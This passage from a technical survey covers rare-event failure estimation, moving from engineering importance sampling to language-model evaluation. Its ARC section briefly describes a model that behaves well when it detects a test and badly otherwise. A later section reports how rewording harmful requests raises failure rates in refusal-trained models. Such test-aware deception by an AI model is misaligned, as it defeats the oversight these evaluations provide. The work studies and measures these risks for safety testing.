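Importance sampling draws from a distribution that makes failures common and reweights the samples, whereas splitting methods approach rare failures through a series of levels. Suppose a crane fails only in storms, which occur on one day in 1,000. An engineer can make half of the simulated days stormy and count each failure as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If 1,000 simulated days contain 15 failures, the estimated failure probability is 15 × 0.002/1,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per day. Plain Monte Carlo would need about half a million simulated days to produce 15 failures.

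### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let f(x) be the density of the input distribution and r(x) the density of the proposal distribution. The tester draws N cases from r, runs the system on each, and computes

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x)/r(x),

where w is the importance weight and I(x) is 1 if g(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each term is

∫ r(x) × [f(x)/r(x)] × I(x) dx = ∫ f(x) I(x) dx = p,

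so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation requires r(x) to be positive at every failure that can occur under f. If r is zero on some failures, no sample ever lands there, and the estimate is too low on average.

An unbiased estimate can still vary enormously. Its squared coefficient of variation is δ² = (M/p² − 1)/N, where M is the average of w²I under the proposal. The best proposal makes M as small as possible, and it turns out to be the true distribution restricted to failures:

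r*(x) = f(x)/p if x fails, and 0 otherwise.

Every sample from r* fails and has weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for r* contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. MCMC can draw samples from r* without p because it uses only ratios of densities, but the tester still can't calculate the samples' weights. In practice, engineers choose a distribution that resembles r* and has a known density.

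Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed how closely the sampling density r must match the ideal density r*. Let D be the average of ln(r*(x)/r(x)) over true failures, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples. If the tester samples from f itself, r*/r is 1/p at every failure, so e^D = 1/p, as expected for plain Monte Carlo.

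Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced this approximate rule with an exact condition. As failures get rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability p converges to 1 only if a failure drawn from the true distribution almost always has a weight much smaller than Np. A sample with weight w adds w/N to the estimate, so the condition means that a single typical failure would add much less than p.

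### Proposals centred on design points

The simplest engineering proposal moves the standard normal distribution so that its centre is at the design point. If a system fails when u ≥ 4, the proposal is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. About half its samples fail, and the weight of a sample is e^(8 − 4u), which is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at the boundary and smaller beyond it. For a boundary at distance β,

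M = e^(β²) Φ(−2β).

With β = 4, M/p² is 5.5, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 450 samples instead of three million. With β = 5, the failure probability is 110 times smaller, but the same error takes only about 570 samples.

Extra inputs make no difference if the boundary stays flat, because the proposal leaves their distribution unchanged and they cancel out of the weight. Unlike FORM, importance sampling can correct for a curved boundary, as Tit and Furon's method for image classifiers does.

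If there are K design points, the engineer can use a mixture of K normal distributions, one centred on each. The program picks a component at random for each sample but calculates the weight from the density of the whole mixture. This prevents a sample that lands far from its own component's centre and near another's from getting a huge weight.

The proposal must also point in the right direction, and errors in direction matter more as failures get rarer. Formulas by Beh and colleagues for a flat boundary imply that a proposal 30 degrees off needs about nine times as many samples at β = 4 and about 3,800 times as many at β = 8. These figures use the e^D rule and assume the proposal is centred at the best distance along the wrong direction.

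### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, finds a proposal without searching for the design point. It chooses the member of a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, that has the smallest D. For the normal family, this is the distribution with the same mean and covariance as r*. That mean and covariance are unknown at first, so the program estimates them in stages.

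1. Start with the input distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw N cases from the current proposal and calculate g for each.
3. Set a threshold so that a fixed fraction of the cases, often 10%, falls at or below it. If the threshold is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Give each case that passes the weight f(x)/r(x), where r is the current proposal.
5. Calculate the weighted mean and covariance of these cases, and use them for the next proposal.
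6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the threshold is zero and step 5 has produced a final proposal.
7. Draw a fresh set of cases from that proposal and compute p̂.

For the system that fails when u ≥ 4, perfect sampling would give the following results if the variance stays at 1.

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Cases that pass | Mean of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | u ≥ 1.28 | 1.76 |
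| 2 | 1.76 | u ≥ 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | u ≥ 4 | 4.23 |

With 1,000 cases a round, the program reaches a good proposal after 3,000 runs. Like subset simulation, it needs a graded g.

Fitting the variance as well gives a proposal that is excellent by the measure D but has an infinite M. Failures in this example are concentrated just beyond the boundary, so r* has a variance of only 0.047, and the best-fitting normal distribution has the same variance. Beh and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, D approaches 0.42 as failures get rarer, so the number of samples needed barely grows. They also show that M is infinite, because the proposal's density falls off much faster than the true density far beyond the boundary. M is infinite whenever the variance in that direction is below one half.

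The estimate will usually still be close, because the failures that the narrow proposal almost never samples, those beyond about u = 5.3, make up only 0.2% of the total. But the formula for δ is no longer meaningful, and the three researchers and Flayac conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work. Keeping the variance at 1 avoids the problem and, as the figure of 450 samples shows, requires few extra samples.

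### Weights in high dimension

Small mismatches in many inputs can ruin an estimate. Suppose every input is standard normal and the proposal is too wide by a factor s in each of n independent directions. In one direction, the average squared weight is

∫ φ(u)²/φₛ(u) du = s²/√(2s² − 1),

where φₛ is the normal density with standard deviation s. The weight of a whole case is the product of its weights in the separate directions, so with n directions the average squared weight is

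(s²/√(2s² − 1))ⁿ.

For s = 1.1 the factor is only 1.0154, but with n = 1,000 it compounds to an average squared weight of about 4 × 10⁶. If the proposal is 10% too narrow (s = 0.9), the average is about 2 × 10¹², and if s² is one half or less, it is infinite.

Weights always average 1 over the proposal, but when their average square is four million, the average of 1 depends on a few extremely large weights that most runs never draw. With s = 1.1 and n = 1,000, a typical weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Most runs of moderate size therefore give estimates that are too low, and a few give estimates that are far too high. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the average squared weight to the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of samples N divided by that average. A million samples from the wide proposal therefore have an effective sample size below one.

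El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2024), in *Optimal projection for parametric importance sampling in high dimensions*, call this weight degeneracy and point out a second difficulty. A normal proposal with 1,000 inputs has 500,500 variances and covariances, and the cross-entropy method must estimate all of them from a limited number of samples. They instead adjust the variance in only a few directions, often one or two, and leave it at 1 in the rest. They prove that the best directions are the eigenvectors of r*'s covariance matrix whose variances λ give the largest values of λ − 1 − ln λ.

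In their tests, these directions gave nearly optimal estimates as the number of inputs grew. However, they estimated the covariance from independent samples of r* and did not count the computation needed to find those failures. They also report that an earlier method using the gradient of g did better when gradients required no extra computation. Neural network gradients usually take little computation.

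Line sampling avoids weights. The engineer chooses a direction that points towards failure, usually the direction of the design point, and draws a standard normal sample. The program discards the sample's component along the chosen direction, then moves along that direction until it finds the distance c at which the system starts to fail. The chance of failure on this line is Φ(−c), and the average over many lines estimates p. If the boundary is flat, every line gives the same answer and one is enough. Each line takes several evaluations of g, and the program has to look for more than one crossing if failure can occur at both ends. The method works well on the earlier example, where the boundary bends around the origin in 1,000 directions and FORM fails badly. In that example, c is typically about −1, and ten lines would estimate the true failure probability of 84% to within about two percentage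 points.

### Failure regions that the proposal misses

Suppose a system fails if u ≥ 4 or u ≤ −3.5, and the tester knows only about the first region. The true failure probability is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the second region contributes 88% of it. With a proposal centred on 4, the chance that a sample lands in the second region is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ten thousand samples will therefore all miss it, and the estimate will be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than an eighth of the true value. The apparent error, calculated from the spread of the samples, will be only 2%.

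The estimator is still unbiased. A sample in the second region would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion, and such samples would bring the long-run average up to the right value, but they won't occur in any feasible test.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this result. As failures get rarer, the estimate from a proposal centred on one of two regions approaches the probability of that region alone, with a small apparent error. They also observed this in a two-input experiment with failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, with an apparent error mostly under 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions fixed the problem. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same example.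 *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the corresponding problem in language models "under-coverage".

A missed region can also be harmless. If the second region in the example begins at −6 instead of −3.5, it contributes only 0.003% of the failure probability, and 450 samples still give an estimate that is usually within about 10% of the true value. Yet M is now so large that the formula for δ gives a required sample size of 2 × 10¹⁶. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues on such grounds that requiring a small variance can be too strict when finding every design point is infeasible. But a tester who has never sampled the second region sees the same results whether it starts at −6 or at −3.5. The paper warns of underestimation and describes the usual criteria as safer where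 they are practical.

A common precaution is to draw one sample in ten from the original distribution and calculate every weight from the resulting mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, and this limit lets standard inequalities bound the error for a finite number of samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) seeks this kind of guarantee for safety tests of controllers. But the precaution does little to find the missing region. In the example with the region at −3.5, only 1,000 of 10,000 samples come from the original distribution, and 79% of runs still miss the region.

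*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) searches for more failure regions while fitting the sampling distribution. It fits a mixture, choosing the number of components during the fitting, and uses a distribution with heavier tails than the normal so that more samples fall far from the current centres. One of its tests has a third failure region that adaptive methods easily overlook. Wider searches like this lower the risk of missing a region without any warning, but they can't show that every region has been found.

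### Finding every design point of a neural network

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, by Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, describes how a program can prove that its list of design points is complete for some machine learning models. The method uses "dominating points", a set of design points chosen so that every failure lies beyond the tangent plane of at least one of them.

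The method first finds the failure nearest the origin and draws the plane through it at right angles to the line from the origin. It then removes everything beyond the plane and finds the nearest remaining failure, repeating this until no failures remain. Each search has to find the true nearest failure, which a gradient method can't guarantee. For ReLU networks, one can write the search as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and the network is linear once these variables are fixed. A similar approach works for random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees.

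The final proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the K dominating points. Because each failure lies beyond one of the planes, its weight is at most K e^(−β²/2), where β is the distance to the nearest point. This bound rules out the billion-fold weights of the previous example. With β = 4, it implies that M/p² is at most about 11K. The bound doesn't explicitly depend on the number of inputs, although a network with more inputs will often have more dominating points.

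They tested the method on a random forest and a neural network that classify telescope images from ten measurements, adding normal noise to one correctly classified example. The random forest had 53 dominating points, and the neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, had 217. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. These models are very small, and the integer program gets harder to solve as units are added to the network.

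Deep-PrAE, a method from Arief, Bai and colleagues, extends the idea to systems whose internal workings are unknown. It trains a small ReLU network to separate failures from safe cases, then finds the dominating points of the failure region the network predicts. Mistakes in the learned boundary could leave out part of the true failure region, so the method deliberately makes the predicted region too large. It treats a case as safe only if a tested case at least as extreme in every input was safe. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling error.

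The bound assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a case fails, every case whose inputs are all at least as extreme also fails. This may be reasonable for some driving scenarios, where harder braking by the car in front makes a collision more likely. It is doubtful for image pixels, since stronger noise can cancel an error as well as cause one.

Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS) gives a closer estimate than Deep-PrAE, but not an upper bound. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues again train a network to build the proposal, but they run the real system on every sample and count only actual failures, whereas Deep-PrAE counts every sample in the predicted failure region. Confusingly, a longer paper on Deep IS, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), calls the upper-bound method "Robust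 Deep IS".

They tested both on a traffic-sign classifier with 32 × 32 pixel images (1,024 inputs) under normally distributed noise. The table gives the number of samples they report for a 10% error.

| Noise per pixel | Method | Samples | Saving over plain Monte Carlo | Estimate divided by plain Monte Carlo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | Plain Monte Carlo | 90,239 | 1 | 1 |
| σ = 0.3 | Deep IS | 44,204 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
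| σ = 0.3 | Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 4.3 | 10.02 |
| σ = 0.2 | Plain Monte Carlo | 18,181,798 | 1 | 1 |
| σ = 0.2 | Deep IS | 418,983 | 43.4 | 1.02 |
| σ = 0.2 | Deep-PrAE | 118,370 | 153.6 | 14.26 |

The 43-fold reduction is impressive for an input of this size, but the comparison is rough. At σ = 0.2 the failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so 18 million plain samples should contain only about 36 failures. That gives an error of about 17%, so the agreement to within 2% must be partly luck. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 50 million samples.

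The proposal was also incomplete, because the program stopped after spending 72 hours finding the first 100 dominating points, and there were far more. The guarantee against huge weights therefore doesn't apply, and only the plain Monte Carlo result shows that the estimate was about right. The saving also excludes those 72 hours. At 1,000 images a second, a computer could have run all 18 million plain samples in about five hours. Deep IS makes more sense when each run is slow, as in a detailed driving simulator.

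### Learned controllers and driving simulators

The inputs to a driving test are usually the behaviour of other traffic and the car's sensor errors. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) fitted a model of human drivers to recorded highway traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to look for collisions in simulation. The estimated probability applies to traffic that behaves like the model.

If the outcome of a test is only "crash" or "no crash", the cross-entropy method has no graded score to follow. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead used data from earlier in the agent's training. A controller that learns by trial and error fails often early in training, and many of these failures occur in the same situations as its later ones. The researchers trained a neural network on these early runs to predict q(x), the chance that a run starting from condition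 x ends in failure. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so that it could make predictions for the final agent.

In their tests, both the starting conditions and what happened afterwards were random, so the same x could lead to either result. M then becomes ∫ f(x)²q(x)/r(x) dx, which is smallest when r(x) is proportional to f(x)√q(x), so the ideal proposal is no longer the distribution of failures. If one of two equally common conditions is 100 times as likely to fail, the tester should therefore sample it only 10 times as often. If q is always 0 or 1, √q equals q and the ideal proposal is again r*.

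To sample from this proposal, the program draws conditions from f and accepts each with probability √q̂(x), where q̂ is the prediction. It runs the agent only on the accepted conditions. If all the predictions are too high by the same factor, the estimate is unaffected, because the distribution of accepted conditions depends only on the predictions' relative sizes.

The experiments tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

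| Agent | With the failure predictor | Plain Monte Carlo | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 750 | 11,000 | about 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

Finding a single failure was much easier, taking an average of 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the median humanoid agent. The saving is larger than for estimation because a search only has to find one bad condition, while an estimate has to cover all of them.

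The predictor can miss failures that appear only late in training. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inadequate if the final agent fails in entirely different ways from its predecessors. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, which helps, and they suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside so that the test takes at most twice as long as plain sampling. They also treat the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor covered the important failures. This inference is reasonable for these agents, but they could confirm the accuracy only because they ran up to 20 million plain episodes for comparison.

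More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, to generate sequences of sensor errors that cause a crash. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) checks such a model against about 8 × 10⁸ plain simulations of a simple driving program at an intersection. The simulations took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures, or about 6 in a million.

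*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied a diffusion model to a commercial self-driving truck planner. In the test scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position had random errors. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three bounds the failure probability at 0.15%. After 1,000 training runs, the diffusion model caused 9 collisions in 300 runs. In four of the nine, braking could no longer have prevented the crash. A second method used reinforcement learning to choose the errors and caused collisions in 95% of runs, but these collisions mostly followed one pattern and required much less likely errors.

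These results show how to find failures in a system where ordinary testing finds none, but they don't give its failure probability. The 3% collision rate was measured under the altered distribution. Converting it to a probability under the original distribution would require an importance weight for every run, and computing those weights requires the density that the diffusion model assigns to each sequence of errors. Warner and colleagues also assumed the original distribution, because measuring real sensor errors is expensive and the measurements apply to only one set of hardware. They chose normally distributed errors that grow with distance, intended to represent the worst a sensor could do while meeting its specification.

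## Importance sampling and activation-based estimates for language models

Importance weights, which Warner and colleagues' truck tests lacked, are easier to calculate for language models. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of the whole answer. A tester who samples from an altered model can therefore calculate every importance weight. The tester can also calculate the weights for random prompts generated from a known formula.

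### Random prompts and one target token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the single-token task that Parulekar and Liu later reused. The prompt is random, and the model "fails" if its most probable next token is one particular target token, which is a harmless stand-in for a real failure.

They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. Each distribution draws every token independently from a list suited to one kind of text. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens, using the reference values from 2³² samples described earlier. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ = 65,536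 runs of the model per estimate. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo would see a target of probability 10⁻⁹ in about one estimate out of 15,000.

Their first importance sampling method, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each one appears. If token x has probability fᵢ(x) at position i, the proposal uses

rᵢ(x) ∝ fᵢ(x) e^(sᵢ(x)/T).

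The score sᵢ(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much token x at position i raises the target's logit on average. The constant T controls how strongly the scores affect the proposal. With T = 1, a score of 3 increases a token's probability relative to a token with a score of 0 by a factor of e³ ≈ 20. The scores and the proposal depend on each other, so the program alternates between drawing prompts and updating the scores. The weight of a prompt is the product of fᵢ/rᵢ over all its positions.

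ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. For example, if the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt are identical, no token helps on its own, so ITGIS has no basis for giving any of them more weight.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead. Its proposal is r(x) = f(x) e^(ℓ(x)/T)/Z, where ℓ(x) is the target's logit for prompt x. MHIS can't sample from r directly, so it uses MCMC, replacing one token at a time and picking promising replacements with gradients. It also has to estimate the constant Z, which is the average of e^(ℓ(x)/T) over ordinary prompts.

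### Recombining observed activations

Both methods return zero unless they find a prompt that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) can give a positive estimate without finding such a prompt. Like GA-AMLS, it works with the activations just before the logits.

1. Run the model on n ordinary prompts, record the activations, and rescale and rotate them as in GA-AMLS.
2. Find the shortest vector in this space that makes the model output the target.
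3. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

The vector in step 2 would be the design point if the activations were normally distributed. With n = 65,536, step 4 covers 4.3 billion combinations, but the program doesn't have to try each one because, for a given b, the values of a that produce the target form an interval. The program can sort the a's once and count how many fall in that interval.

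Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme in one of every 10,000 prompts. About seven recorded activations have an extreme a and about seven have an extreme b, but probably none has both. Recombining the values of a and b gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, which is right if a and b are independent. The true probability is zero if the two extremes never occur in the same prompt, and 10⁻⁴ if they always occur together. Step 1 removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

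Wu and Hilton also included a simple baseline that assumes the target's logit margin is normally distributed and estimates the target's probability from the margin's mean and standard deviation. This is much like the reliability index that engineers used before Hasofer and Lind.

### A ranking that did not last

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the baseline, which was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens, whose effects ITGIS misses, matter more in larger models. The results also varied with the type of text, with MHIS doing better on hexadecimal strings and ITGIS doing much better on Spanish words.

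This ranking relied on a correction that a tester could not apply in practice, because it requires the reference probabilities that the tester is trying to estimate. Wu and Hilton's loss is the one with α = 2 in the earlier discussion of GA-AMLS, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the reference probabilities. The constant b makes estimates of zero positive, which keeps the loss finite, and a and c can shrink estimates that are consistently too high.

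Parulekar and Liu scored the uncorrected estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed an error in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results. The table gives the average losses for three of the eight distributions on the four-layer model, using the symmetric setting, α = 1.5.

| Type of prompt | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 309 | 1,520 | 46 | 134 |
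| Capitalized words from code | 1,167 | 561 | 91 | 13 |
| Python code ending in a colon | 152 | 768 | 34 | 11 |

An estimate ten times too high or too low has a loss of about 3. An estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵, so the high losses for MHIS and ITGIS come mostly from estimates of zero. QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens. Its loss of 91 is the same as if it overestimated every probability about 2,200-fold. The worst tokens heavily affect these average losses, so QLD's typical error is smaller. Even so, none of the four methods is accurate enough to rely on for a single token.

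The task is also very different from the failures that worry developers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out.

### Estimates that do not depend on finding a failure

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which remained more interested in activation-based methods even though they performed worse in the comparison. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why with the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. The probability is still easy to estimate, because if the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each particular output has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

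The estimate comes from knowing how the function works and assuming its parts are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks. One concern is a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and badly otherwise. The inputs that trigger the bad behaviour might be as hard to find as an input that produces a given SHA-256 output. A tester could still estimate the chance of a catastrophe under a very broad input distribution that gives every possible real input some probability.

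ARC's other reason is that training can push an estimate down if a developer can calculate it as a smooth function of the model's weights. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on the network's structure might also reduce failures that nobody has found. But it could equally make the network violate the estimate's assumptions, which would lower the estimate without lowering the failure probability.

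QLD still requires samples of activations. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 follow-up by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Hilton and colleagues, uses no samples. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of successive layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Parulekar and Liu explain that its algorithms approximate the distribution of the activations layer by layer, using cumulants. The first two cumulants of a distribution are its mean and variance. The third and fourth describe its asymmetry and the heaviness of its tails, and are zero for a normal distribution.

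As a simplified example of such a calculation, suppose a unit adds up 1,000 independent ReLU outputs from the previous layer, half with weight 0.05 and half with weight −0.05. If the input to each ReLU is standard normal, its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The sum then has mean 0 and variance 1,000 × 0.05² × 0.34 = 0.85. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the sum exceeds 5 is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Including the fourth cumulant raises this estimate by about 8%. The calculation requires no samples and takes no longer for rarer events. In a real network, the units in a layer share inputs, so they are not independent, and the algorithm also has to track how they vary together.

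These algorithms can beat Monte Carlo sampling on wide random networks, including for rare events in which an output crosses a threshold. But the independence assumptions are reasonable there because the weights are random. Training adjusts the weights jointly so that units work together, and the activations of trained language models include large outliers that a few cumulants describe poorly. The distribution of prompts also has no simple formula, unlike the normal distribution. The result shows that estimation from structure can work in a favourable case, but trained language models are very different from that case.

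### Repeated answers to the same harmful request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fixed the prompt and estimated q(x), the chance that a randomly sampled answer fails. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests, without trying to trick the models. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as a failure. The table compares one "greedy" answer, made by always taking the most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

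| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these models therefore resemble the imaginary model B from the first section, whose failures never show up in a greedy answer.

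With this many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never failed. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge labelled an answer as harmful for only 17.9% of requests, so such mistakes affect at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers if they are spread evenly over requests. The judge may make more mistakes on other models.

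### Keeping the weights usable over a long answer

To estimate q(x) with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the same model that they had altered internally to give harmful answers more often. The weight of an answer is a product over its tokens:

w = ∏ (original model's probability of the token)/(proposal's probability of the token).

Multiplying a ratio for every token causes the same problem in long outputs as having many inputs did in the previous section. If the average squared ratio is 1.05 at every token, the average squared weight over 300 tokens is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million, so the estimate depends on a few very large weights.

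Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. First, the proposal mixes the two models at every token, giving a fraction α of the probability to the original model and 1 − α to the altered one, so no single ratio can exceed 1/α. Second, the proposal uses the altered model only for the first few tokens. The original model generates the rest of the answer, so every later ratio is exactly 1. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, the average squared weight in the example falls from 2.3 million to 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7.

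The two measures work best together. Engineers can limit every weight to 10 by drawing one whole sample in ten from the original distribution, but here the mixing happens at each token, so the per-token limits multiply. With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is about a thousand after 10 tokens and about a million after 20, so the switch must come early to keep the limit low.

Switching from the proposal to the original model early in an answer is reasonable if the opening mostly determines whether the model refuses. Suppose the original model begins to comply once in 10,000 answers, the proposal does so half the time, and 80% of complying answers are harmful. If every complying answer has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is the original model's true rate of harmful answers. The method would help much less with a failure that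 starts late in an answer, such as an error in the last step of a long plan, because the original model would be generating the text by then.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to tune the strength of the alteration, the value of α and the switching point on 10% of the requests. They then used the same proposal for every request.

### How well the estimates agree with plain sampling

With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with plain Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 answers. On two milder failures, flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, the method was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer failures.

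The factor of 10 to 20 could be too low or too high. Reference values from 10,000 answers are too noisy to reveal a much larger saving. They are also biased for the rarest failures, because the comparison excluded requests whose reference value was zero. If q(x) is 10⁻⁵, about 90% of reference runs find no failure and are excluded. The rest give values of 10⁻⁴ or more, which are at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore supports the method well for probabilities of about 10⁻³ and above, but only weakly below 10⁻⁴.

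Some reported estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to check by plain sampling. An estimate that low means the harmful answers in the sample were extremely improbable under the original model. Phi-4 may also fail on the same request in more probable ways that the altered model seldom produces, which is the missed-region problem from the previous section.

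### The effect of rewording a request

Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording, about 200,000 times higher.

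Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, and the low estimates are the least reliable. But plain sampling confirms the effect is large. The researchers drew 100 answers for each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the wording that had the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
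|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

An accurate value of q(x) for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the average over all prompts. If one wording in 25 fails 19% of the time and the other 24 almost never fail, the average failure rate is about 0.8%, but a tester who tries one wording at random has a 96% chance of measuring a rate near zero.

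### Tilting the distribution of whole texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also fixed the prompt, but they needed no altered model. They used a method from statistical physics that starts with a graded failure score s(x) for the complete text x. If p(x) is the model's own probability for the text, the tilted distribution is

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(λs(x))/Z(λ).

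A larger λ makes high-scoring texts more common, and the constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score were standard normal, a tilt of λ = 4 would move its mean to 4 and leave its variance at 1, giving the same proposal distribution that engineers centre on a design point at distance 4.

A language model can't sample directly from a tilted distribution, so the program uses MCMC. It takes a complete text, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. If the new text has a higher score, the program accepts it. If the score falls by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−λd). In one of Dorman and colleagues' examples, a new ending lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91 and is accepted with probability 0.87, which corresponds to λ = 0.1. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the new ending, so the program doesn't need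 them.

The program runs chains at several values of λ and combines them. Gently tilted chains cover ordinary texts, strongly tilted ones cover extreme texts, and neighbouring chains overlap. If a fraction αₖ of the samples comes from tilt λₖ, the weight of a text is

w(x) = 1/Σₖ [αₖ e^(λₖs(x))/Z(λₖ)].

Each Z is unknown, but it is the average of e^(λs(x)) over the original distribution, so the program can estimate it from the combined, weighted samples. The program starts with guesses for the Z's, calculates the weights, uses them to improve the guesses, and repeats until the values stop changing. This works only if the ranges of neighbouring tilts overlap enough, because the program cannot estimate how much rarer the texts on the far side of a gap are.

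### Results on a small story model

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They scored failure with a readability index that rises with word and sentence length, so a high score means the text is much too hard for a child. Each completion was 100 tokens long. They compared the method with ordinary sampling of 4.2 million completions, using about the same number of generated tokens for both.

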